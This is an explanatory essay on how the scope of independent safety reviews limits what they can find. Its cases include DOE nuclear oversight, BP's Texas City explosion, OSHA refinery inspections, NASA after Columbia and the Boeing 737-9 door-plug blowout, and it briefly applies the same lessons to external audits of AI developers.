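# Targeted and comprehensive independent safety reviews, from nuclear plants to AI developers

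## What does the scope of an independent safety review decide?

An independent safety review is an examination of an organisation's safety by people who do not answer to those who run the work. Such reviews are common in nuclear energy, oil refining and aviation, and outside assessors have more recently begun similar work at companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Every review has a scope: the topics, sites, period, documents, people and systems that reviewers are allowed or required to examine. Some reviewers are given a short list of hazards to study closely, while others have to judge whether the whole safety programme works, meaning the people, rules, controls, checks and decisions through which an organisation manages its hazards. Few have the staff, time or access to do both, so the scope largely determines what reviewers can discover and how reassured anyone should be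 by a report that finds no problems.

### Why a good record proves little

An enterprise is high-hazard when its failures are rare but their consequences severe. The US Department of Energy, which owns nuclear laboratories, weapons plants and waste sites, grades its nuclear facilities by how far the harm from an accident could spread, regardless of how likely an accident is. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the scheme in *Nuclear Safety* (2008). An accident at a category 1 facility, such as the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, could have significant consequences beyond the site boundary. At a category 2 facility, the consequences could reach beyond the facility but would stay within the site, and at a category 3 facility they would stay in the immediate area. All three categories count as high-hazard, and GAO found 205 such facilities,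 including two in category 1 and 152 in category 2.

Catastrophes are rare, so a plant's accident record is a poor guide to how safely it is run. Suppose a well-run plant has a catastrophe once in 1,000 years on average and a badly run plant has one once in 50. If catastrophes occur at a constant rate, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the average interval between them. Over 20 years, the well-run plant has a 98% chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and the badly run plant has a 67% chance. An observer who initially thought a plant equally likely to be well or badly run would, after 20 years without a catastrophe, put the chance that it is well run at only 59%.

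A lack of accidents can hide safety problems, as shown by the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured about 170 during the startup of a distillation tower. According to the *Urgent Recommendation* (2005) of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal body that investigates chemical accidents, most of the tower's 17 startups since April 2000 had shown abnormally high pressures and liquid levels. The refinery did not investigate them as near misses. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP set up after the disaster under former Secretary of State James Baker, warned that time without an accident is "not necessarily an indication that all is well" and may breed complacency. A reviewer therefore has to examine equipment, procedures and decisions as well as the accident record.

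Insiders could do this too, and mostly they do, so the case for outsiders rests on conflict of interest. The Department of Energy regulates the safety of most of its own nuclear facilities, and the programme offices that oversee its contractors' safety also have weapons, research and clean-up missions to deliver. GAO assessed the department's independent oversight office against five criteria for countering this conflict: independence from the programme offices, technical expertise, the ability to carry out reviews and have the findings addressed, power to enforce the rules, and public access to its reports. It judged that the office fell short on all five. The department called the draft report fundamentally flawed and rejected two recommendations, for independent review of facilities' safety analyses and for a presence at the sites, as expensive and redundant. An outsider who checks anything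 will repeat work that an insider has already done, so the complaint about redundancy has some force. But the oversight office had relied on the programme offices to keep its database of facilities up to date, and it did not know that 31 of the 205 facilities lacked a safety analysis meeting rules set in 2001.

### Breadth and object

A targeted review is confined to named hazards, systems, claims or events. In a comprehensive review, the reviewers judge whether the safety programme as a whole is effective. A review's breadth, meaning the number of topics it covers, is a separate choice from its object, meaning the kind of thing it examines. The object may be a physical hazard, such as fire or radiation, or the management system through which an organisation controls all its hazards. Both targeted and comprehensive reviews can examine either.

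| | Physical hazard | Management system |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Fire protection at one plutonium building | How nine nuclear contractors correct known safety problems |
| **Broad** | Every potential hazard and accident condition at one nuclear facility | Safety culture, management systems and corporate oversight at BP's US refineries |

In the fire example, the U.S. Department of Energy's independent assessors reviewed only fire protection, and only at Building 332, the plutonium facility at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

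A review of physical hazards can be very broad without being comprehensive in the sense used here. An example is a check of a facility's "safety basis", the technical analysis in which the contractor describes the work, evaluates all potential hazards and accident conditions, and sets out the controls and procedures that will keep the facility safe. A reviewer who checks this analysis covers every hazard on paper but does not learn whether people follow it. GAO found that 67 of the 205 high-hazard facilities were operating under at least one temporary departure from their approved analysis in December 2007. These departures were 340 days old on average and were expected to last an average of 930 days.

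The narrow review of a management system is the least familiar of the four. Between 2019 and 2023 the U.S. Department of Energy (2024) had its independent assessors examine how nine contractors corrected known safety problems. They reviewed 3,898 recorded problems and judged that the contractors had handled about three in four adequately. Those handled badly tended to be the more complex problems or near misses to something serious. Eight of the nine contractors had worked out the causes of no more than 23% of the problems reviewed. One contractor rated a potentially fatal near miss from a falling object lower than its own procedures required, and so used less rigorous tools to find the cause. Two more near misses of the same kind followed within three months. The assessors also found 25 adverse trends in nuclear safety programmes that six contractors had either not noticed or not resolved.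 Although the review covered only one function, contractors rely on that function to deal with every kind of hazard, so the assessors had found a systemic weakness, meaning a fault in how an organisation works that can appear in many places.

BP's panel was an example of the remaining combination. It examined corporate safety culture, safety management systems and corporate oversight across the company's five US refineries, and reported "material deficiencies" at all of them. Its remit was wide but, as the U.S. Chemical Safety Board pointed out, did not include finding the root causes of the explosion that led to its creation.

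A targeted scope is also different from targeting, which means choosing which sites to inspect. An overseer with many sites usually targets by risk. The guidelines that GAO examined called for inspections every two to four years at sites with higher radiological risk, on a schedule that also took account of the number of facilities and the diversity of missions at each site. The scope of these inspections was still broad, because inspectors sampled across the site's environment, safety and health programmes. A review can instead cover one topic at several sites, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *Environment, Safety and Health Assessments* page calls "Targeted Assessments". The eight assessments behind the department's *Lessons Learned from Assessments of Safety System Management* (2023) were of this general type, covering the management of safety systems at high-hazard nuclear facilities.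 Targeting left eight of 22 sites with high-hazard facilities uninspected for five years, whereas a review of one topic can reach every site but leave all other topics unexamined.

### What a conclusion can claim

Accountants have exact terms for what a reviewer may claim after a given amount of work, and these terms carry over well to safety. The relevant standards, set by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), cover non-financial subjects as well as accounts. Assurance is the degree of confidence that a reviewer's conclusion justifies, given the evidence examined. The IAASB's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (Revised)* (2013) distinguishes two levels of assurance.

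For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce "engagement risk" to an acceptably low level, then states a positive opinion. Engagement risk is the risk of giving an inappropriate conclusion when the information under review is materially wrong. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and gives a conclusion in negative form, stating whether anything has come to their attention that suggests a material error. ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from the English accountants' institute, notes that engagement risk never falls to zero, so neither level provides certainty.

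Agreed-upon procedures give no assurance. Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), the practitioner and the hiring party agree on the procedures in advance. The practitioner carries them out and reports the factual results, and readers draw their own conclusions.

Suppose a refinery has to test 400 pressure-relief valves every year. A reviewer giving reasonable assurance could write that the refinery had, in all material respects, tested its valves as required. With limited assurance, the reviewer could write only that nothing had come to light to suggest otherwise. After agreed-upon procedures, the reviewer might report checking 40 entries in the register against test certificates, finding matching certificates for 38, and being unable to find the other two. The reader would then decide whether two missing certificates out of 40 is a serious matter.

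Agreed-upon procedures do not lead to a conclusion, but they are so specific that different practitioners who follow them should arrive at equivalent results. No one can promise that for a judgment about safety culture. According to the AUASB, the Australian standard-setter, an assurance practitioner decides how much evidence to gather by assessing what would matter and where the risk of error lies. Someone working through an agreed list has made no such assessment and so cannot tell whether the evidence is sufficient to support a conclusion. For the same reason, the IAASB requires every report on agreed-upon procedures to include a warning that other matters might have emerged if the practitioner had done more.

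These levels of assurance describe how strong the evidence is about a stated subject, not how much the subject covers. A reviewer can offer reasonable assurance about relief valves and none about anything else, or limited assurance about an entire safety programme, so a phrase like "independently assured" means little until the reader knows both the level and the subject. In AI, one scale can combine the two. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for outside audits of leading AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company provides and draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and also cover more of the company's systems, processes and risks. A reader who sees a higher level still has to work out how much of the difference is wider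 coverage and how much is stronger evidence.

A report of "no problems found" covers only what the reviewer agreed to check. Most of the people who died at Texas City were in or around trailers within 150 feet of the vent stack. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recorded that the refinery had a policy on where to place such buildings and had carried out the required management-of-change analysis before it put the trailers there. A reviewer who had agreed to check only that the policy existed and that the analysis had taken place would have correctly reported no problems. The review would not have covered whether the trailers were in a safe place, or the tower's faulty level transmitter, whose repair managers had put off until after the startup.

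No reviewer looks at everything, but leaving items out of a representative sample is different from excluding a topic from the scope. The Department of Energy's assessors chose their 3,898 problems to be representative, so their results support an estimate for the problems they did not examine. A topic outside the scope had no chance of selection, so the results support no estimate for it. Good results on valves could count as evidence about alarms only if there were a further reason to link them, such as one competent maintenance team looking after both. That reason has to come from outside the review, and it fails if somebody picked the valves because they were known to be in good order. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a partial unit, such as one component tested in isolation, as if it were enough to judge the risk of the whole.

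### Who sets the scope

The limits of a review come from a legislature, a regulator, the reviewers or the organisation under review, and often from several of these.

When a legislature sets a reviewer's scope by law, that scope can be hard to change. Gaps can also open between two reviewers' scopes without anyone intending them. Congress set up the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee the Department of Energy, but the board covers only the department's defence nuclear facilities, including the designs of new ones. In 2008 the department's own oversight office had no role in reviewing the safety basis of any new facility, so at non-defence sites that work fell largely to the programme offices whose missions the facilities served.

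A regulator can hire the reviewer or prescribe the procedures, and the IAASB standard allows for both. A prescribed list of procedures makes companies easier to compare. Companies can also see from it what the reviewer will look at.

Reviewers who choose their own topics can follow the evidence. Assessors at the U.S. Department of Energy choose theirs based on performance trends, new or changed requirements, and gaps in what they know about a site, though senior managers can also direct them to a subject. Reviewers with this freedom may be accused of choosing convenient criteria. The department made that complaint about GAO, which had measured one office against GAO's own criteria and had stated that it did not intend to assess safety management comprehensively across the department.

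The organisation under review has the most to gain from a scope that makes it look good. The IAASB tells practitioners to watch for procedures selected to bias the report's readers, and to decline work if they know the procedures are inappropriate for the work's purpose. In AI, according to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access to non-public information through private contracts, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

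A review can have value even when its subject commissioned it. BP formed and paid for the Baker panel, but on terms that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had set out beforehand. The panel was to have full access to relevant data, corporate records and interviews with employees. The board listed subjects that the report had to cover, from leadership and resources to near-miss reporting and the siting of occupied buildings. It asked for an external chairperson, employee representatives and outside experts, and for a report within 12 months that the workforce and the public could read. BP could comment on the draft to correct factual errors, but the panel kept sole responsibility for what it published.

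## Why do overseers narrow their reviews?

Overseers who favour focused reviews argue that experts are scarce, and that a reviewer with fewer topics can study each one more deeply and finish sooner. Specific findings are also easier to check and enforce, and the organisation under review loses less working time. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, has tried both broad and focused inspections on the same hazards. It began with broad inspections of chemical plants and refineries but rarely carried them out, and after the Texas City explosion it turned to lists of specific questions.

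### A broad inspection that few plants received

OSHA had a good reason to start with broad inspections. After making 40 inspections in chemical manufacturing under a special programme in 1985 and 1986, it concluded that its usual checks for compliance with safety standards were not enough to find potential catastrophes, and that inspectors needed to look at management systems as well as physical conditions. In 1989 an explosion at a Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. Three years later OSHA introduced its process safety management standard, which requires companies with large quantities of dangerous chemicals to analyse hazards, maintain equipment, control changes to the plant and investigate incidents.

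OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1992), an instruction to its inspectors, made the Program Quality Verification (PQV) inspection the main way to enforce its process safety standard. OSHA expected these inspections to be "highly resource-intensive" and warned that it could do only a limited number each year. Inspectors evaluated the employer's programme against every element of the standard, then compared the quality of its procedures with accepted industry practice. Finally, they verified that people followed the programme by reading records, interviewing employees at different levels and observing one or more process units chosen by the team leader, who needed special training and experience in the chemical industry.

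Federal OSHA made only nine planned PQV inspections between 1995 and March 2005, none of them at a refinery, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report on Texas City. States that run their own workplace safety programmes made another 48, including six at refineries. The targeted industries had 2,816 facilities, so at this rate federal and state inspectors together would have needed about 500 years to visit each one once. Federal inspectors also made 77 unplanned PQV inspections, 21 of them at refineries, but unplanned inspections usually follow an accident, complaint or referral and are shorter and narrower.

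Before the explosion, the Texas City refinery had received one planned process safety inspection, in 1998, under a local programme. Afterwards OSHA identified more than 300 wilful violations there, many of them breaches of the process safety standard, and fined BP over $21 million. In the previous 20 years the agency had collected $77,860 in penalties from the site.

OSHA was short of experts. An official in one of its Houston offices told the board's investigators that the office had the country's only fully trained and experienced process safety team, with three or four members. But OSHA was also inspecting the wrong sites. It chose sites for general inspections largely by injury rate, and Texas City's recorded rate was a third of the industry average, even though several workers had died there in the year before the explosion.

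Other governments had found enough qualified inspectors. British regulators spent 80 to 150 days a year inspecting each of the country's nine refineries, using teams that included specialists in mechanical engineering, instrumentation and human factors. In Contra Costa County, California, five engineers inspected each of 48 hazardous facilities once every three years. An agency cannot train such people in a few months, so a shortage of inspectors is a good reason to narrow a review in any given year, but a shortage that lasts a decade also reflects what the government has chosen to pay for.

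### From open-ended inspections to lists of questions

The Chemical Safety Board recommended more comprehensive inspections like the PQV, and more inspectors qualified to do them. In June 2007, OSHA instead launched a National Emphasis Program for refineries, a planned campaign of inspections aimed at particular hazards. OSHA explained in *Petroleum Refinery Process Safety Management National Emphasis Program* (2007) that PQV inspections had taken a lot of resources because of their "broad, open-ended approach". It wanted to inspect every refinery under its jurisdiction within two years, apart from those in its voluntary safety recognition schemes.

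OSHA gave another reason in 2010 testimony published by the Department of Labor. Injury rates are a poor indicator of explosion risk, and they leave out the contract workers who do much of the most dangerous work at many refineries. An overseer that cannot tell which plants are dangerous has a strong argument for checking a few things at every plant before reviewing a handful in full.

At each refinery, the team leader chose one or more process units, and inspectors worked through two lists of questions about them. One list was fixed and had 18 headings, including relief systems, blowdown drums, operator training and the siting of buildings. Headquarters changed the other list every few weeks and did not publish it. If a question on the changing list did not apply to the unit, inspectors had to replace it with the next item on a reserve list, so they could not pick an easier one. If inspectors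 found a number of deficiencies, they could extend the inspection to other units.

These lists still covered management systems, including the control of changes, incident investigation and the follow-up of audit findings. But inspectors no longer had to evaluate the whole programme, so they could spend more time checking whether people did what the documents required. This mattered because OSHA had typically found that refineries and large chemical plants had extensive safety paperwork but did not follow it adequately. The lists also matched their fixed questions with possible violations, so inspectors knew which answers could support a citation, OSHA's formal notice of a breach. Staff with less training could handle topics such as hot-work permits and emergency planning under a more experienced colleague.

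The programme took about twice as long as planned. Eight months after the launch, inspectors had reviewed 17 of 81 targeted refineries, according to ISHN's *OSHA audit uncovers refinery violations nationwide*. By October 2010 they had opened inspections at 53 and had five left, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Increasing Emphasis on Chemicals, Refineries* (2010). They finished in 2011. Even so, the programme greatly increased coverage. OSHA's Region 6, which includes Texas, had 51 refineries and had made no planned PQV inspections at them in the decade before the explosion. Safety+Health's *Regional spotlight* reports that the region inspected 40 refineries under the new programme and found process safety deficiencies at nearly all of them.

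It is less clear that the lists saved time on each visit. Barab (2012), in *OSHA's Refinery & Chemical National Emphasis Programs*, put the average refinery inspection at 1,000 hours, compared with 25 for an average OSHA inspection. In 2007, OSHA had said that comprehensive refinery inspections often took hundreds of hours and sometimes thousands, a range that includes Barab's average. OSHA reached more refineries partly because it had decided to send trained inspectors to all of them. Before 2007, accidents, complaints and referrals had prompted 73% of its process safety inspections.

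Barab, a senior OSHA official, reported that inspections under the new method averaged 11.2 citations, more than earlier process safety inspections, although OSHA had expected the method to find fewer violations per inspection. Most of those earlier inspections were unplanned, so the comparison does not show that inspectors find more with a list than they would in a planned, broad inspection. Barab also reported many "off-script" citations, for violations that inspectors noticed while pursuing the listed questions. This is some evidence that a good question can lead an inspector to problems outside its subject.

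OSHA narrowed its inspections further when it moved on to chemical plants, of which there were about 28,000. It had hoped to start in 2008 but postponed because its staff were busy investigating an explosion at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Georgia, EHS Today reported. The pilot began in July 2009 with a short, changing list of questions, so that inspectors could make more, shorter visits. By October 2010 they had made 136 inspections, about one for every 200 plants in the country.

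In 2017 OSHA moved refineries into the chemical programme and ended the separate refinery programme. The Chemical Safety Board accepted the question lists as an alternative to the comprehensive inspections it had asked for, and closed its recommendation. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2019) refers to new training courses, stricter experience requirements and 704 trained federal and state staff. It gives no figures for what the inspections found or prevented, so the board's acceptance is weak evidence that the lists work as well as comprehensive inspections.

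### Leaving the rest to another overseer

An overseer may also narrow a review because someone else already covers the remaining topics. The US Department of Energy gave this as its main justification for limiting its independent oversight office, the Office of Health, Safety and Security. It wanted the office's inspections to complement the work of its programme offices without duplicating it. In 1999 the department withdrew independent overseers from its sites, judging them redundant and less effective than programme office staff. When it created the office in 2006, it moved many nuclear safety experts to the programme offices to strengthen oversight there.

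GAO drew up its criteria for independent oversight in 1987 and later updated them, mainly by adding enforcement. Besides lacking a role in approving new facilities, the office fell short of these criteria in other ways. It had no part in decisions to let a facility operate outside its approved safety analysis. Two of the five critical nuclear safety posts in its enforcement branch were vacant. It generally did not check whether a correction had worked until it next inspected the site, about three years later at the seven sites with the most high-hazard facilities and six years later at smaller ones. Nine of the 25 most frequently cited violations were at least as common in 2007 as in 2005. The public generally could not see the office's reports on safety deficiencies at these sites.

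The department objected to GAO's report but generally agreed with three of its five recommended actions. GAO revised the other two, which the department had rejected, to allow cheaper options, such as moving experts from programme headquarters, inspecting more often or placing a few people at the largest sites. The department also had some support from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which considered the existing structure satisfactory, though only for the facilities within the board's own jurisdiction.

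Overseers can reasonably divide work if each knows what the others are doing. The oversight office did not even know which facilities lacked an up-to-date safety analysis, and the programme offices it relied on had the conflict of interest that made independent oversight necessary. Duplicating reviews is useful here, because a second examination is the only way to learn whether the first was any good.

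### Whether a narrow finding has wider effects

A narrow review would be easier to defend if a penalty for one hazard made managers more careful about others. Mendeloff and Gray (2005), in *Inside the Black Box*, tested three possible responses to an OSHA inspection. Employers might correct only the cited violations, improve their compliance with all OSHA standards, or pay more attention to safety in general, including hazards that no standard covers. Each response should reduce a different range of injuries.

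Mendeloff and Gray combined inspection records with confidential injury data from 16,036 manufacturing establishments for 1992 to 1998, which gave them 50,276 year-to-year changes to analyse. They sorted injuries that kept people off work according to how closely OSHA standards addressed the cause. Many standards deal with machines that can trap a worker, for example, but none dealt with strains from lifting. For each type of injury they estimated an equation of this form:

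Δln(injuries) = *a* + *bP* + *c*₁Δln(employees) + *c*₂Δln(hours) + industry and year effects + error

Here Δln is the year-to-year change in the logarithm, which is close to the percentage change when the change is small. *P* is 1 if the plant had an inspection with a penalty in the current year or the previous three, and 0 otherwise. A negative *b* means injuries fell after such inspections, relative to other plants, allowing for changes in staff and hours. Mendeloff and Gray used changes because plants with more injuries receive more inspections, which would make inspections look harmful in a simple comparison. They left out accident investigations because the injury causes those inspections.

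In plants with fewer than 250 workers, exertion injuries fell the most, although OSHA standards did not address them. The standards did address injuries to workers struck by objects and workers caught in or compressed by equipment, but these fell by only an estimated 0.6% and 0.7%, and neither reduction differed reliably from zero. Citing a specific standard could still have a specific effect, as citations for missing protective equipment reduced the injuries that such equipment prevents. The overall pattern fits the idea that penalties make managers pay more attention to safety in general.

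But the effect seems to have been small by then. Gray and Mendeloff (2002), in *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, estimated that an inspection with a penalty reduced injuries by about 15% in the earliest years studied, starting in 1979, by 8% in 1987–91, and by a statistically insignificant 1% in 1992–98. They could not explain the decline. In the last period, they found preventive effects only at plants with up to 250 workers, especially non-union plants with fewer than 100.

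Complaint inspections, which outnumbered planned ones in the 2005 sample, also make it harder to tell whether inspections reduce injuries. If workers complain during an unusually bad year, injuries may fall afterwards even without an inspection. A study of randomly assigned inspections in California avoids this problem and also found that inspections reduce injuries, according to ISHN's *Workplace safety inspections save lives, don't destroy jobs*.

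None of this research compares narrow inspections with broad ones. The research also measures ordinary injuries, which are a poor predictor of the risk of an explosion.

Texas City shows the risk of relying on a narrow review to have wider effects. In 1992 OSHA cited a blowdown drum and stack at the refinery as unsafe and recommended converting it to a closed system with a flare. The equipment was similar to the drum and stack that released the flammable liquid in 2005. Amoco, which then owned the refinery, drew up a plan in 1993 to eliminate all its blowdown stacks, so the company understood that the problem went beyond one drum. It did not carry out the plan, which would have cost $400 million.

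### Good and bad reasons for a narrow scope

Overseers rarely admit to narrowing a review for a bad reason, and one decision can have several motives, so it is more useful to ask what the narrower scope achieves and whether anyone can check. OSHA said shorter lists would help it reach every refinery, and outsiders could count the refineries it reached. The Department of Energy said its programme offices already covered the topics it had taken from independent overseers, but it had left those overseers poorly placed to check this.

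The worst reason to narrow a review is to avoid an unwelcome finding. The clearest sign of this is a scope that reviewers cannot widen when they find something worrying, because an organisation with something to hide would insist on that limit. OSHA's inspectors, by contrast, could move on to other units when the first one looked bad. It also matters who picks the questions. At refineries, OSHA's headquarters chose them and kept the changing list secret beforehand, which made it harder for a company to fix only what inspectors would check.

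Secrecy afterwards is harder to justify. The Department of Energy withheld some safety reports partly because it feared attacks on nuclear facilities, which is a serious reason to remove sensitive details. It also wanted to avoid alerting contractors and programme offices to possible enforcement, but that only justifies delaying publication until the enforcement is over.

Overseers can narrow their reviews for bad reasons without being dishonest. OSHA used injury rates to choose its inspections because it had the data, so it paid less attention to rare disasters that the data could not predict. According to GAO, the Department of Energy reduced its oversight office's role partly to improve relations with the programme offices. Cooperation helps reviewers get information, but an overseer who drops a topic because the people under review dislike questions about it is in effect letting them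 set the scope.

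## Why do narrow reviews miss weaknesses that run through an organisation?

Even when there are good reasons for a narrow scope, it can hide a systemic weakness, because such a weakness cuts across topics. A company that fails to correct known problems may have a faulty valve in one unit and an untrained operator in another. If one reviewer examines only valves and another only training, each can report accurately without learning that the two faults have the same cause. Narrow scopes hid systemic weaknesses in different ways at NASA after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, at Boeing before a panel blew out of a new airliner in 2024, and at an Army laboratory that shipped live anthrax for over a decade in the belief that it was dead.

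### A list drawn from the last accident

Many hazard lists begin with an accident, as OSHA's refinery list did with Texas City. This is sensible because known causes recur. But managers who put off repairing a level transmitter may next put off replacing a corroded pipe, and a list built around the transmitter may not include the pipe.

NASA worked from a list of this kind after Columbia broke up over Texas in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. An independent board investigated and found technical, managerial and cultural problems. According to the Return to Flight Task Group's *Executive Summary* (2005), the board made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before the next flight. NASA had set up the 26-member task group in 2003 to check the agency's progress on those 15.

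The Return to Flight Task Group could consider both general and specific recommendations, but only those from the accident board, and it did not propose remedies. In an interim report (2004), the group quoted one member who compared its job to a baseball umpire's, calling balls and strikes in a zone that the accident board had defined. That job did not include judging whether NASA's management worked well in general.

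The group recognised what this left out, and in the same report it separated NASA's technical task from its managerial one. The technical task was to deal with the consequences of assumptions that had already proved wrong, for example by removing sources of foam debris and developing ways to repair the shuttle's heat shield in orbit. The managerial task was to build an organisation that could identify *other* faulty assumptions. A reviewer can fairly easily check whether engineers have developed a repair method, but it is much harder to check whether an organisation will notice a problem that nobody has yet identified.

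The group did well within its assigned scope. Flight International reported that the group concluded NASA had not met the recommendations to stop the external tank from shedding foam and to harden the shuttle against impacts. NASA launched Discovery in July 2005 anyway, and foam came off again, the same kind of failure that had destroyed Columbia. Discovery returned safely, but Agence France-Presse (2005) reported that NASA was unlikely to meet its September target for the next flight while engineers looked for the cause.

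### What reviewers see outside their mandate

Seven members of NASA's Return to Flight Task Group wrote in an annex to the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* that its assessments, "taken one-at-a-time", might leave an impression of accomplishment that did not fit NASA's effort as a whole (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005). The seven included a former astronaut, two management experts and a former Navy undersecretary, WRVO (2005) reported. They believed that NASA still put schedule ahead of safety, tolerated lax engineering and was unwilling to learn from its mistakes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Seen as Improving but With a Ways to Go*. They blamed a lack of consistent leadership.

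The report included these views only because NASA asked members for personal observations. Its administrator, Michael Griffin, wanted the criticism attached so that the agency would not seem unwilling to hear it. But the group's charter required it to give NASA a summary of its findings before the launch, and that summary did not include the seven members' criticism. Government Executive's *Task force members rap NASA effort to return shuttle to flight* (2005) reports that William Readdy, who had led the return-to-flight effort, complained about the omission and said the seven had rewritten their text after liftoff. The criticism therefore came too late to affect the decision to launch, and the new foam loss could have influenced what they wrote.

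Not all the other members shared their opinion. Richard Covey, the group's co-chair, thought NASA had done a competent job and was accepting risk appropriately. He told WRVO that some things can only be learned by flying. The annex is the judgement of a well-informed minority, and the return of one shuttle could not settle who was right. But the case shows that reviewers can spend two years watching an organisation, form a view of how it is run, and have no place for that view in their official findings.

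Reviewers often have good reason not to comment on matters outside their mandate. They may have little evidence on them and no right to ask for more, and the organisation has no duty to reply. OSHA's inspectors could issue "off-script" citations at refineries because they had legal power to cite any violation they saw. The task group's members had no such power over NASA's management, and Griffin declined to endorse their observations until officials had considered the whole report.

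### Faults at the joins between topics

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 lost a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit opening, while climbing away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The aircraft had been in service for about two months. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, traced the failure to four bolts that were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. Its report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), reconstructs how they came to be missing.

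In September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, found five faulty rivets beside the door plug. Spirit AeroSystems, the fuselage supplier, had to fix the rivets, but needed Boeing's door team to open the plug because only that team could do so. The one team member who had experience opening such plugs was on leave. Somebody opened it anyway, without creating the "removal record" that Boeing's procedures required. That record would have listed the steps for putting the bolts back and required a final inspection. Somebody then closed the plug during a shift when nobody from the door team was working. Nobody the NTSB interviewed said they knew who had opened or closed it.

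The next day a quality inspector approved the area for insulation blankets, which would hide the empty bolt holes. The inspector verified that workers had completed the documented repairs, including the rivets, but had no prompt to check the plug because there was no record of its removal.

An outside review of the rivet repairs would have found good rivets, and a review of the original door-plug installation would have found that Spirit had fitted the plug correctly, bolts included, before the fuselage reached Renton. The fault arose in the handovers between the supplier, the door team and the quality inspectors, and it depended on the absence of a document that would have linked their work. Review topics tend to follow the way an organisation divides its work, so a handover that neither of two departments takes responsibility for can also be left out of both reviews.

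Joins like this one are also hard to catch by watching the work. The NTSB found records of workers opening or removing a door plug on only six aircraft between the start of 2022 and September 2023, at a factory that built about 30 or more aircraft a month. Inspectors from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees aircraft makers, rarely audited work outside the weekday first shift, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). Somebody closed this plug on the second shift, and even an inspector who was there that evening would have needed luck to see it, because final assembly of the 737 involves more than 2,400 processes.

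### Small findings that nobody adds up

In the 12 months to September 2023, FAA inspectors completed 76 audits at Boeing's Renton factory. Most examined particular products, parts or processes, and only one was a comprehensive audit of the quality system. Within each audit's scope, inspectors usually chose what to examine based on their own experience and what was happening on the factory floor. One senior FAA official told the inspector general's auditors that new inspectors often have a narrow range of experience and choose areas they already know. No one was assigned to combine the audits' findings into an overall picture of Boeing's production.

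The 76 audits identified 68 alleged breaches of the rules. None specifically mentioned Boeing's instruction on removing parts, which required a removal record. Yet the inspectors the NTSB interviewed knew the instruction had a history of problems. Between 2018 and 2023 it came up in 16 compliance issues across Boeing's production lines, nine disclosed by Boeing and seven raised by the FAA. These included missing paperwork for a panel, unauthorised removal of fire-extinguisher lines and a wing panel that came off in flight. The FAA accepted Boeing's corrective actions, but the problems continued.

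Some of the corrections probably made things worse. Boeing substantially revised the instruction 11 times between 2013 and 2023. A Boeing vice president told investigators that when workers failed to follow it, the company tried to clarify it or add information, and it became more and more complex. By the time Boeing built the Alaska Airlines aircraft, the instruction was over 50 pages long and listed more exceptions to the removal process than occasions for using it. Each addition may have been a reasonable response to the latest finding, but workers struggled to use the resulting document. A reviewer who checked only whether Boeing had responded to each finding would have counted every revision as a success.

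The DOT Office of Inspector General found several reasons why the FAA did not combine such findings. Inspectors had to classify each breach as isolated or systemic, but had no guidance on how often a breach had to recur to count as systemic. At the 737 factory, they recorded 107 breaches in inspection and testing over three fiscal years and classed three as systemic. They classed faulty work instructions as an isolated problem, although Boeing used the same instructions on every aircraft.

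The FAA did not require Boeing to find the root cause of a breach that an inspector labelled isolated. In February 2023 one inspector found five breaches in the handling and storage of parts during a single audit and labelled all five isolated. Boeing quickly corrected each one and did not have to explain why there were five. Audits at Renton found fewer than one breach on average across all topics, so five of the same kind were unlikely to be a coincidence unless the February audit was unusually large.

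The FAA's records were little help. Its policy required tougher enforcement for repeated breaches, but inspectors could not easily search the case system for earlier ones and relied on memory. The FAA also destroyed records five years after closing a case unless it had a reason to keep them longer. A separate audit database recorded a manufacturing process only when an inspector found something wrong with it, so the FAA could not tell whether three breaches had come from three audits, which would suggest serious trouble, or from a hundred, which might not.

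When somebody did add up the findings, the picture changed. In August 2023 an FAA official drafted a request to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for its own 737s and 787s again, citing a steady improvement in quality. The inspector general's auditors took the official's data on final inspections of 737s and fitted a straight line to the monthly averages:

average issues per inspection = *a* + 0.091*t*

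Here *t* is the number of months since December 2020 and *a* is the starting level. The slope implies that by July 2023 inspectors were finding nearly three more issues per aircraft than at the start. The increase could reflect worse work by Boeing or more thorough inspections, but it does not support the claim of steady improvement.

Boeing had a safety management system that might have connected its own findings. The FAA had formally audited the system only once, in June 2021, six months after Boeing introduced it, and found no breaches. Boeing later told the inspector general's auditors that it handled manufacturing breaches in a separate quality system, which was not connected to the safety management system. In June 2023, Boeing began a risk assessment of parts removals, partly because the problems kept recurring, but it had not finished the assessment when the plug blew out.

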